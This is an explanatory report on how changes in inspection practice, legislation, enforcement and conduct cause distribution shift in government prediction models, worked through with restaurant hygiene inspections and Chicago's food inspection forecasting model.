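# How changes in a public service make government prediction models fail

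## How a public service produces the data a model learns from

Government agencies use predictive models to decide which restaurants, tax returns or people leaving prison their limited staff should look at first. Such a model is a statistical rule that uses facts about a new case to estimate the chance of some outcome, such as a hygiene violation or a reconviction. Analysts fit the rule to past cases from the agency's own files.

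Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making*, interviewed 27 people who build or manage such models in five countries. They point out that agencies keep these files for operational reasons, such as logging arrests or working out tax bills, and that modelling is a secondary use. When an agency changes the way it works, the files change too, and a model fitted to the old files can fail even if nobody outside the agency behaves differently. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on.

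Restaurant hygiene is a good place to watch this happen, because researchers have studied several American inspection services in close detail.

### From the kitchen to the database

On any given day, a restaurant's refrigerator either keeps the chicken cold enough or it doesn't. This true condition exists whether or not anyone checks it, and on most days nobody does.

The condition can be recorded only if the service first picks this restaurant to inspect. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, examined Florida's restaurant inspections from July 2003 to March 2010. State law required two visits per fiscal year and administrative rules required three, yet about 20 to 40% of restaurants received only one regular visit a year. In *Division of Hotels and Restaurants Improves Operations But Not Meeting Inspection Goals* (2005), OPPAGA, the legislature's audit office, attributed the shortfall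 mainly to staffing cuts, changed field procedures and trouble with new handheld computers. These problems were unrelated to food but helped determine which kitchens had a record.

How a service chooses which places to visit matters as much as how often it visits. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) compared routine inspections in two cities with inspections of restaurants flagged by FINDER, a model that identifies likely sources of foodborne illness. Inspectors judged 52.3% of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those inspected routinely. An estimate based on the flagged restaurants would greatly overstate how many of the routinely inspected ones were unsafe. There would also be no results for restaurants that neither kind of inspection reached, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Because of this problem, Chicago's health department used only routine inspections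 to build its model, excluding those prompted by complaints, according to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019).

Choosing the restaurants at random would solve this part of the problem. Random selection removes the chooser's discretion, so it guards against bias even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this reasoning back to the early twentieth century. The protection holds only on average, and any single sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. Brazil's federal anti-corruption auditors, for example, chose local governments at random, as Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) note in *Beyond Ads*.

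A lottery does nothing about the inspector, though. Two inspectors can stand in front of the same refrigerator and write down different things. *Does Peer Review Work?* describes a randomized trial with the health department of Seattle and King County in which pairs of inspectors visited establishments together and scored them separately. They disagreed 60% of the time. An account on Stanford Law School's page *Daniel E. Ho* traces the disagreements to differing views of how large a risk was and of how the health code applied to the case at hand. (With no referee in the kitchen, the trial could establish that inspectors differ but not which of them was right.)

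The Florida records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. After adjusting for the restaurant, month and year, Jin and Lee estimated that inspectors ranged from about 6 violations per visit below the reference level to 16 above it, excluding a few outliers. The average visit produced 7.9 violations. One inspector's standards can also change within a day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* found that inspectors cite more violations just after visiting an establishment with worse compliance. These are differences in strictness, the probability that an inspector records a breach that exists.

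The law also affects the data, because inspectors can cite only what the code forbids, and codes change. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a model Food Code for states and localities to adopt. The 2022 edition added a duty for the person in charge to ensure that staff keep food at the proper temperature while it thaws (FDA, 2023). Where a state adopts that text, a manager who has never monitored thawing food commits a violation that did not exist under the earlier edition.

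The last step is coding the violations. Florida's form in these years had 55 items: 18 critical violations, 26 non-critical violations and 11 "risk factors". Around March 2004 the state moved some non-critical items into the risk-factor group, so Jin and Lee excluded all earlier inspections from their analysis. For one of the moved items, the same inspector could cite the same dirt in February and April, and the database would show a different kind of violation.

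The recorded outcome enters the database last. Other services produce data through a similar sequence, though the steps differ. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that his team wanted to predict offending but had to predict conviction instead, which also depends on whom the police and the courts pursue.

### Four kinds of shift

Some notation makes the rest easier. Write x for the features of a case, meaning the facts that the model takes as input: the restaurant's age, its type, its past violations. Write y for the recorded outcome, with y = 1 if the inspector cites a violation and y = 0 otherwise. Training is the stage at which analysts fit the model to cases with known x and y. Deployment is its use on new cases, for which only x is known. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

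P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the mix of restaurants in the data. P(y|x), which a prediction model estimates, is the chance that a restaurant with features x gets a citation. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, observe that modellers typically assume the training data represent the place where the model will be used, which means assuming that P(x, y) is the same in both.

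In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a city might start sending its inspectors to more food trucks and fewer hotels. A truck with a given history is as likely to receive a citation as before, but the model now has to score many trucks after training on few.

In a label shift, the share of cases with each outcome, P(y), changes, while the features typical of each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. Suppose one feature is the number of customer complaints, and a mild winter brings rats into twice as many kitchens. If inspectors never miss a rat, the kitchens they record as infested attract complaints at the same rate as before. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A label shift also changes P(y|x), since two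 complaints now point to rats more strongly than before. But because P(x|y) stays fixed, P(y|x) can change only in a constrained way, which makes it possible to repair the model.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) without any such constraint. For example, if the health department tells its inspectors to stop overlooking cracked floor tiles, an old restaurant with cracked tiles goes from a low chance of a citation to a high one, even though the restaurant itself hasn't changed.

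The term feature shift comes from Henderson and colleagues, who use food inspection as their example. Amendments to the US Food Safety Modernization Act can require businesses to report new information, or old information in a new form, so a model built on last year's columns may be unable to take this year's data as input. Florida's reclassification is a milder case. A model with "risk-factor violations at the last visit" as an input would have kept running after March 2004, even though the meaning of that input had changed. Such a change enters the data twice, first in y and later in x, because the outcome of one inspection becomes part of the history used to predict the next.

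The literature uses these names loosely. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) applies "label shift" to any change in P(y|x), and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses "concept drift" for every change in the process that generates the data. The definitions above apply throughout this report.

A change in which restaurants the service visits is a covariate shift only if the service chooses them using facts that the model also has. In the FINDER comparison, the flagged restaurants were more likely than the routine ones to be unsafe at every risk level. For a model whose only feature is the risk level, P(y|x) therefore depends on who drew up the list of visits. Switching from one list to the other is a concept shift for that model, even if inspectors' standards and conditions in the kitchens stay the same.

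The distinction matters because only some shifts can be detected from the features. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so the inputs alone would not reveal the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures less extreme shifts in a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, the precision of its answers fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact new shares brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the link between input and outcome changed and the inputs did not, reweighting could not help because there was no change in the inputs to adjust for. Fresh labels helped with a shift of 5%, but recalibrating on them also reduced the number of answers by roughly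 half, and at 10% the recalibrated system abstained on every request. These experiments are very different from the work of a health department, so the figures won't carry over. But there too, features that have not changed cannot reveal a change in how they relate to the outcome.

### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A model can fail in one respect and still work in another. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the restaurants it gives a 20% chance of a citation receive one. Ranking accuracy is how well the model places riskier cases above safer ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn cited restaurant had a higher score than a randomly drawn uncited one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than ranking the restaurants at random.

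In an invented example, a model predicts the chance that inspectors will cite each of 300 restaurants. It gives one group of 100 a 10% chance, another 20% and the third 40%. In the first year inspectors cite 10, 20 and 40 of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.69. Then the department cuts the time allowed per visit, and inspectors cite only half as many restaurants in each group (5, 10 and 20). Every prediction is now twice the actual rate, and a manager who had planned for 70 follow-up visits gets 35. But the riskiest group is still cited four times as often as the safest, and the AUC falls only slightly, to 0.66. This small drop occurs only because some bad kitchens now count as clean.

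Conversely, a model that gave all 300 restaurants the first-year average of 23% would have been perfectly calibrated over that year but useless for deciding which ones to visit first.

A department needs well-calibrated scores if it acts whenever a score passes a fixed threshold, or if it sets its staffing by the expected number of violations. If it uses the scores only to order its visits, it can tolerate poor calibration for a long time. In the example, the ranking stayed correct because strictness fell equally everywhere. If the hurried inspectors had skipped only the large kitchens in the riskiest group, the ranking would have become wrong too.

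### Where the changes come from

Four sources of change act on this chain, and they enter at different points.

How a service collects data affects which cases it records and how findings are entered in the database. In 2005, according to a Cato Institute summary, King County revised its health code and gave inspectors a checklist covering only the critical violations, which were roughly half of the total. A prompt on a form can change what an inspector notices, so a new form is a possible cause when the data change. New equipment is another. Jin and Lee adjust for whether an inspector carried a handheld computer because their earlier work found that the device affected the results.

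Legislation can change what counts as a breach, as with the thawing chicken, and it can also change who is in the data. The justice ministry's modeller told Veale and colleagues that new sentencing rules bring "influxes of different sorts of people" into prison, which for a model of reoffending is first of all a covariate shift. Legislation is easier to plan for than the other sources of change because it comes with a date. Henderson and colleagues suggest building such advance knowledge into the model, and observe that most existing methods adjust only after the data have changed.

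Enforcement patterns govern where officers look and how strictly they judge, and they often change without any formal decision. A police modeller described to Veale and colleagues what followed when an intelligence officer acted on a tip-off and began investigating car washes for human trafficking. There had been hardly any trafficking reports before. The model soon predicted trafficking at car washes and almost nowhere else, and in the modeller's words the team had "produced models that tell us where car washes are". (If the predictions then send more officers to car washes, the result is a feedback loop, in which a model shapes the data for its own retraining.)

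Finally, the policy problem itself can change, as when somebody invents a new tax shelter or a new way of claiming a benefit twice. This changes the true condition, but the records may not show it. Until an auditor happens to look, returns that use the new shelter are recorded as unexamined or, worse, as clean.

The first three of these are changes in the service, and the last is a change in people's conduct. For anyone deciding what to do about a failing model the difference is basic, yet the recorded outcomes do not contain it. Let π(x) be the chance that an inspected restaurant with features x really is in breach, and s(x) the strictness of its inspector. If inspectors never invent a violation, then

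P(y = 1|x) = π(x) s(x)

Training data contain only the citation rate, which is the share of restaurants in breach multiplied by the share of breaches that inspectors record. Suppose 40% of some type of restaurant are in breach and inspectors record half of the breaches, so the citation rate is 20%. A year later the rate is 30%. The kitchens may have got worse, so that 60% are now in breach. They may have stayed the same while inspectors began recording three-quarters of breaches. They may even have improved, with only 30% in breach, while inspectors began recording every breach. The right response differs in each case, even though the model's error is the same.

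*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that when a model pools all past records without representing the decisions and interventions behind them, its estimate for given features averages outcomes from cases that were handled differently. That estimate can easily become wrong when the way cases are handled changes.

Richer records sometimes make it possible to separate the two factors. Jin and Lee found that an inspector new to a restaurant reports 27% more violations than a returning one. Part of the gap comes from conduct, since restaurants learn what their regular inspector cares about and clean accordingly, and part comes from the service, since inspectors seem to become less attentive once they know the place. After adjusting for each inspector's own standards, Jin and Lee still found 13 to 18% more violations on a new inspector's visit than on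 the previous inspector's second one, which they attribute mostly to attention. This analysis required knowing which inspector made each visit, which items that inspector tended to cite, and who had made the previous visit. A model whose features describe only the restaurant lacks this information. If Florida rotated its inspectors more often, recorded violations would probably rise, and such a model could not distinguish that rise from one caused by dirtier kitchens.

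## What theory predicts when a rule or practice changes

The formula P(y = 1|x) = π(x) s(x) assumes that inspectors never cite a clean kitchen. Inspectors sometimes misread a thermometer or misremember the code, so the formula needs another term.

### One citation rate, several explanations

Take a group of premises that look alike on paper. Let π be the share in breach of the rule in force, and let a be the inspectors' strictness (s in the earlier formula). Let b be the rate of false citations, meaning the chance that an inspector cites premises that comply. A citation can arise because the premises are in breach and the inspector records it, which has probability πa, or because they comply and the inspector cites them anyway, which has probability (1 − π)b. The recorded rate r, the share of inspected premises that receive a citation, is the sum:

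r = πa + (1 − π)b

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the law of total probability, where a is the test's sensitivity and 1 − b is its specificity.

Suppose 20% of the premises are in breach, inspectors record 70% of breaches, and they wrongly cite 2% of the premises that comply. Then the share of premises cited is r = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.156, or 15.6%. A year later, this share is 11.52%.

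Three different changes could each give r = 0.1152. First, the legislature may have loosened the rule, for example by raising the maximum temperature for chilled food from 5°C to 8°C. Refrigerators running at 6 or 7°C are then no longer in breach, so π drops to 0.14 although no refrigerator has changed temperature, and r = 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 0.1152. Second, the rule may have stayed the same while owners bought better refrigerators, which also lowered π to 0.14 and gives the same calculation. Third, the rule and the refrigerators may both be unchanged, but inspectors now record only 49.6% of breaches, so r = 0.20 × 0.496 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.1152.

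Per 10,000 inspections, the cases look like this:

| | In breach | Rightly cited | Wrongly cited | All citations | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2,000 | 1,400 | 160 | 1,560 | 600 |
| Rule loosened | 1,400 | 980 | 172 | 1,152 | 420 |
| Conduct improved | 1,400 | 980 | 172 | 1,152 | 420 |
| Strictness fell | 2,000 | 992 | 160 | 1,152 | 1,008 |

The database contains only the "all citations" column. Inspectors miss more than twice as many breaches in the last row as in the two above it, and nothing in the citation count gives this away. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help either. Ten times as many inspections would pin down r more precisely and leave π and a as uncertain as before. (The count does rule out one explanation. Even if inspectors stopped making false citations altogether, 1,400 citations would remain, so a change in b alone can't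 produce the drop.)

The drop in strictness closely resembles a label shift but isn't one, because a label shift requires the features typical of each outcome to stay fixed, and those of the uncited group change. In the simple case where b is zero, the cited premises have the same mix of features as before, because they are still a random draw from the premises in breach. But the uncited group now contains more missed breaches, so its features move towards those of bad kitchens.

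An analyst who knew a and b could solve the equation for the true share:

π = (r − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With last year's numbers it gives 0.136 / 0.68 = 0.20, as it should. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* explains, for medical tests, that the analyst needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application at hand. A health department seldom has such estimates for its inspectors. Even the paired inspections in King County could not provide them, because nobody knew which inspector was right. If the department knows only that a is between 0.5 and 0.9, a recorded rate of 15.6% could mean that anywhere from 15.5% to 28.3% of premises are in breach.

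An outdated estimate of a is worse, because it gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the department once measured a = 0.70 and still uses that figure after strictness has fallen to 0.496. The estimator returns (0.1152 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 0.14, and the department concludes that hygiene has improved. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, states that the estimator is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". That may be a fair assumption about a laboratory test, but it is a poor one about inspectors who have just received new instructions.

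### How the choice of premises changes the rate

Now suppose the inspectors are perfect (a = 1, b = 0) but the department decides where they go. In a group of premises with identical features, half have drawn a customer complaint, which the model's data leave out. The breach rate is 30% among premises with a complaint and 10% among those without one, so it is 20% for the whole group.

If the department picks premises at random, the recorded rate is 20%. If 80% of its inspections follow complaints, the rate is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 26%. A model fitted to those records would give each of these premises a 26% chance of a violation, even though no inspector has made a mistake.

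Selection can also account for the 11.52% above. Suppose again that inspectors record 70% of breaches and wrongly cite 2% of compliant premises, and that half of last year's inspections followed complaints. Then 20% of the inspected premises were in breach. If the department closes its complaints line and the share of complaint-led visits drops to a fifth, only 14% of the inspected premises are in breach (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10). The recorded rate is again 11.52%, although the law, the kitchens and the inspectors' standards have not changed.

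The standard example of selective labels comes from bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if the judge released that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on earlier decisions, as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out. The bias is probably in the opposite direction from the one in food inspection. Judges tend to jail people who seem dangerous, perhaps because of something said in the courtroom that isn't in the file, so released defendants are likely to be safer than jailed ones with the same recorded features. Inspectors visit premises where they expect problems, so those premises are likely to be worse than the ones they skip.

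In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) state formally that, among cases with the same x, the chance of the outcome differs between tested and untested cases. Their application is medical, but they list government inspections and tax audits among the other settings where this problem arises. They note that, without further assumptions, it is possible that all the untested patients have the disease or that none do. Likewise, if a department inspects 10% of similar premises and finds 26% of those in breach, the true share in breach across the whole group could be anywhere from 2.6% to 92.6%.

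Analysts can narrow that range if they know why the department chose the premises it did. In the example, they would need to add complaints to the data. They could then estimate 30% for premises with a complaint and 10% for those without, weight the two equally, and get the correct 20%. This works only if the data include everything that both influenced the choice and was related to hygiene. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data, the records generally give only a range for a model's performance.

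The correction also requires that every kind of premises had some chance of being inspected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable, because decision-makers find some cases so obvious that they never choose them. A department that inspects only premises with complaints has no records from which to estimate the 10%.

Ordinary testing won't expose the error. Analysts usually set aside part of the old records, fit the model to the rest and check its predictions against the part they set aside. In the example, that part also has a rate of 26%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded influences on selection spoils the evaluation as well as the predictions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation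 of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to evaluation data coming from the same decision system that the new model is supposed to improve.

Balachandar and colleagues fix the overall rate of a disease in their model at a published figure, which constrains its estimates for people without a test. Their data cover 54,746 younger women. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and about 3% of those received a breast cancer diagnosis. If the overall rate is 2%, the rate among the unscreened women must be about 1%. In tests on simulated data, the constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate. A food department has no equivalent of a cancer registry, so it would probably have to get its overall rate from a random inspection sample.

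Differences between decision-makers also provide information. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, a lenient judge's files contain outcomes for the sort of defendant a stricter judge would have jailed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, use this to compare an algorithm with the judges. In their simulation, following the algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without more crime. These estimates of what would have happened depend on cases being assigned nearly at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same kind of difference in a method called contraction, which compares a model's performance with that of people.

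### When the ranking survives

Citations can still put premises in the right order when nobody knows π. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out when they do. They start from the recorded-rate formula applied to each case separately:

r(x) = π(x)a(x) + (1 − π(x))b(x)

They assume that a(x) is greater than b(x) for every x, so that a breach always makes a citation more likely. If a and b are also the same everywhere, the formula becomes

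r(x) = b + (a − b)π(x)

This is a straight line with an upward slope, so premises with a higher chance of being in breach always have a higher chance of a citation, and ranking by either chance gives the same order. When strictness falls from 0.70 to 0.496, the line gets flatter but the ranking stays the same. If a equalled b, the line would be horizontal, and citations would carry no information about hygiene.

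The measured AUC still falls when strictness does, as it did in the example of the 300 restaurants. Suppose a model's scores have an AUC of 0.80 against the true condition. When a and b are the same everywhere, wrongly recorded outcomes multiply the AUC's distance from 0.5 by one minus the share of cited premises that comply minus the share of uncited premises in breach. From the table, these shares are 160 out of 1,560 and 600 out of 8,440 before the change, so the factor is 0.83 and the measured AUC is 0.75. After strictness falls, the factor is 0.75 and the measured AUC is 0.72, although the AUC against the true condition is still 0.80.

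Thresholds are more fragile. Suppose the department wants to act whenever premises are at least as likely as not to be in breach. For a model fitted to last year's citations, the right cut-off is a predicted citation rate of 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 36%. Strictness then falls, the predictions come out too high, and the analysts refit the model to the new citations. The predictions match the citations again, but a predicted 36% now corresponds to a true chance of breach of (0.36 − 0.02) / 0.476, or about 71%. With the cut-off still at 36%, the department unintentionally acts only on premises at least 71% likely to be in breach. Keeping the old model would have been better. If the kitchens had improved instead, refitting would have been right.

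The ranking itself fails when strictness varies with the features. Suppose 20% of premises in the north of a city are in breach and 30% in the south, but northern inspectors record 90% of breaches and southern inspectors record 50%. With b at 2% in both places, the recorded rates are 19.6% in the north and 16.4% in the south. A model fitted to these records would direct inspectors to the north, where breaches are less common. Henderson and colleagues warn of this problem and note that inspectors of workplaces, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants also differ from one another. They recommend estimating each inspector's error pattern alongside the true condition of each facility, and argue that agencies shouldn't deploy algorithms blindly in inspections until the algorithms can correct for such errors.

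Differences between inspectors do less harm if the department assigns inspectors to premises at random. Each type of premises then faces the same average strictness, and the straight line above holds for the averages. If each inspector always covers the same area, the effects of the inspector's habits and of the neighbourhood can't be separated in the data. A change in the assignment system can therefore damage a model's ranking even if no inspector changes how they judge.

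Strictness can also vary somewhat without changing the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking holds if inspectors err most often where the true outcome is most uncertain, as long as the errors depend only on the level of risk and the rate of missed breaches does not rise relative to the rate of false citations as risk increases. Hurried inspectors who skip the large kitchens in the riskiest group violate the last condition because they miss more breaches where risk is highest.

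Selection can also put groups in the wrong order in a ranking. Suppose the premises in the complaint example are cafés, 20% of which are in breach, and that 22% of the city's bakeries are in breach. If the department inspects bakeries at random but chooses cafés mostly in response to complaints, the recorded breach rate is 26% for cafés and about 22% for bakeries, so cafés rank above bakeries.

Giving a model more information, such as the area where a person lives, can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters if it is trained on a stand-in for that outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with arrest as a stand-in for crime. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch more of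 them. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet may still be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of offending.

They turn this into a rule that a feature should be left out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They prove that when such a feature enters a model linearly, leaving it out lowers the average squared error on the true outcome. They also tried the rule on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, comparing a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Whenever people from such areas were less likely to reoffend than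 others with the same age and record, the model without the policing feature had the better AUC for reoffending.

Nobody knows who really reoffended, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the offending. When they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the larger model did better. Their rule therefore needs a judgement about the true outcome that arrest records cannot settle. They had a firmer test in health care, where the data included both spending and illness. A model that left out past spending and demographics found more of the patients with several chronic diseases than one that used all the variables, at every programme size they tried.

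Leaving out the area has another advantage when a service's practice may change. A model that uses the area learns, in part, where the police currently patrol, and that information goes out of date when the patrols move.

### When people respond to the rule

The calculation for the loosened temperature rule assumed that every refrigerator stayed as cold as before. But some owners who used to aim for just under 5°C will now aim for just under 8°C to save electricity, and a few will overshoot. If this brings the share in breach to 17% rather than 14%, the recorded rate is 13.56%. An analyst who had checked last year's temperature readings against the new limit would have forecast 11.52%.

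The economist Robert Lucas made the general form of this argument in 1976, against the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Modelers estimated relations from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and held them fixed when predicting the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that these relations result from the decisions of firms and households, who act partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the old relation no longer holds. For example, if inflation lowers unemployment only when people don't expect it, a policy of high inflation will soon stop lowering unemployment because people will come to expect it.

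Applied to inspections, the Lucas critique is about π(x). Strictness and selection are up to the service and can change whatever the owners expect, but conduct depends on what owners think inspectors will do. The Florida restaurants that cleaned according to their regular inspector's preferences were already behaving this way. Now suppose a department announces that it will double its visits to premises with a recent violation. Those premises have a new reason to clean up, and past violations become a weaker sign of present ones. (If the model's own predictions set off the response, researchers call it performative prediction.)

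The critique shows that a relation can break when policy changes, not that it will. Whether it breaks depends largely on whether people notice the change and have enough at stake to respond. Owners can hardly react to an unannounced change in inspectors' training. Some relations don't involve expectations at all. A worn door seal, for example, lets warm air into a refrigerator whatever the legal limit is. Lucas proposed building models from relations grounded in people's preferences and in technology, which he expected to hold when policy changed. Other economists test whether a relation is stable, and trust it more if it has already held through several policy changes.

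Saria and Subbaswamy describe a machine-learning version of the search for stable relations. The analyst draws a diagram of how the data arise, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the arrows that are likely to change. An algorithm then finds which parts of the process the model can use without its predictions depending on the marked arrows. In the refrigerator example, the analyst would mark the arrows that lead from the temperature through the law and the inspector to the citation, but not the arrow from the worn seal to the temperature.

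This approach doesn't need data from the new regime, which may not exist yet. But the analyst has to anticipate the change, and a model protected against changes in one part of the process can't use any useful information from that part. The approach is also still subject to the recorded-rate formula. In inspections, the stable relation is often the one between the features and the true condition, and if the files contain only pass or fail, the analyst can't fit that relation without knowing how strict the inspectors were.

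### When the columns change

A new law can also cause a feature shift. Writing about imported food, Henderson and colleagues contrast feature shift with price changes or new standards inside the facilities, which can alter how the features relate to non-compliance. When that relationship changes, a model loses accuracy but still runs, whereas after a feature shift it may not run at all.

Suppose importers must start reporting the temperature of each shipment during transport. The old records don't include it. The agency could ignore the new data and keep the old model, but it might give up its best predictor. It could fit a new model to the new records alone, but for the first months there would be too few to make the model reliable. Henderson and colleagues mention the compromise of converting old and new records into a common, smaller set of features. They add that these conversions have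 no theoretical guarantees when an agency keeps choosing new cases based on earlier results, as inspection agencies do.

Abolishing a column causes the opposite problem, because the model still requires an input that no longer arrives. Somebody will notice the missing input, but a redefined column, like Florida's risk-factor count, produces no error message.

Henderson and colleagues call a statutory revision an "a priori indicator" of drift, and their pandemic example suggests how an agency could use a statute's known starting date. A health department deciding where to send tests could use a disease model's forecasts as well as past results, because the model can account for new strains and policy changes before they show up in the results. Similarly, the food department could check last year's temperature readings against the new limit and forecast a recorded rate of 11.52% before the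 law takes effect. This requires the actual readings, so a department that stored only pass or fail could not do it.

The forecast is also useful after the rule changes, because a rate of 13.56% would mean that something other than the wording of the rule has changed. Owners may have let their refrigerators warm up until 17% were in breach, or the share in breach may be 14% as forecast and inspectors may have started to record about 85% of breaches instead of 70%. The date alone isn't enough to tell which happened, although a sudden jump on the day the rule changes points more towards the inspectors, since owners presumably take a while to adjust.

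The cause of a shift is harder to identify when a law changes several things at once. A new act may bring a new form, training for inspectors and a different list of premises to visit, all on the same day. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, consider most real shifts to be compound, meaning that more than one part of the distribution changes at once. The department then knows when its data changed but still has to find out whether π, a, b or the choice of premises was responsible.

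## Restaurant inspections in Chicago

Chicago's health department began using a prediction model in January 2015. Over the next few years, inspectors began to cite more violations, although the law had not changed. On 1 July 2018, the city introduced a new food code, a new inspection form and new enforcement rules. Outsiders could study how these changes affected the model because the city had published the model's code and training data.

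### The model and its test

According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, about three dozen inspectors were responsible for more than 15,000 food establishments. The city built a model so that they could first inspect the places most likely to have a critical violation, the most serious class. An independent study by Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, reports that the city's analysts fitted the model to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. In 14.1% of these, the inspector recorded at least one of the code's 14 critical violations, such as food at the wrong temperature. The model's target is y = 1 for an inspection with at least one critical violation and y = 0 for an inspection with none.

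The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₆x₁₆

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of a critical violation. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e^β, whatever the other features are. Ten of the 16 features describe the restaurant and its surroundings:

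- whether the last inspection found a critical violation, and whether it found a serious one (the next class down)
- the time since that inspection, and whether the business licence is more than four years old
- whether the place has an alcohol licence or a tobacco licence
- the day's high temperature
- recent burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for garbage carts nearby

The other six indicate which of six groups the inspector belongs to. The city formed the groups to protect inspectors' identities and gave each group a colour.

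The inspector's group has by far the largest weights. A restaurant with both a critical and a serious violation at its last inspection has about twice the odds of a critical violation as an otherwise identical restaurant with neither. Replacing an inspector from the brown group with one from the purple group multiplies the odds by 17.5, which would raise a 5% chance of a critical violation to 48%.

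Published accounts disagree about which inspector the feature refers to. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the previous inspector's group. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) take it to be the current inspector's group, and the City of Chicago lists "Inspector assigned" among its predictors. The second reading fits the test data well. Of the 99 restaurants linked to the purple group, 43 had a critical violation, which is close to that group's own citation rate. The first reading would also fit if the same inspectors usually came back. The rest of this section uses the second reading.

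The city tested the model on 1,637 routine inspections that its staff made in their usual order in September and October 2014. Inspectors found critical violations at 258 establishments, 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the test. Analysts then reordered the same visits on paper, from the highest predicted chance of a critical violation to the lowest, keeping the number of visits per day unchanged. This put 178 of the 258 (69%) in the first half. Inspectors would have found critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, but they would have reached some restaurants with violations later. Montgomery County, Maryland, found violations three days earlier when it tried the algorithm, according to Thompson in *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*.

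The simulation carries each result over to the new date, so it assumes that a restaurant with a violation in late October would also have had one in early September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for food storage and food temperature violations, which inspectors find more often in summer. They also found more of these violations in warm weather in 8,783 inspections at the 51 most common restaurant chains, after adjusting for the chain. The simulation also keeps the original inspector for every visit, and this matters more.

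### Six groups of inspectors

The purple group found a critical violation in 40.6% of its inspections in the training data, and the brown group in 2.4%. The table gives Kannan and colleagues' figures for all six groups. It also gives the citation rate that Singh and colleagues calculated for each group at premises that another group also inspected.

| Group | Training inspections | Citation rate | Rate at shared premises | Model coefficient |
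|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 40.2% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 25.2% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 15.1% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 9.2% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 6.7% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 2.5% | −1.306 |

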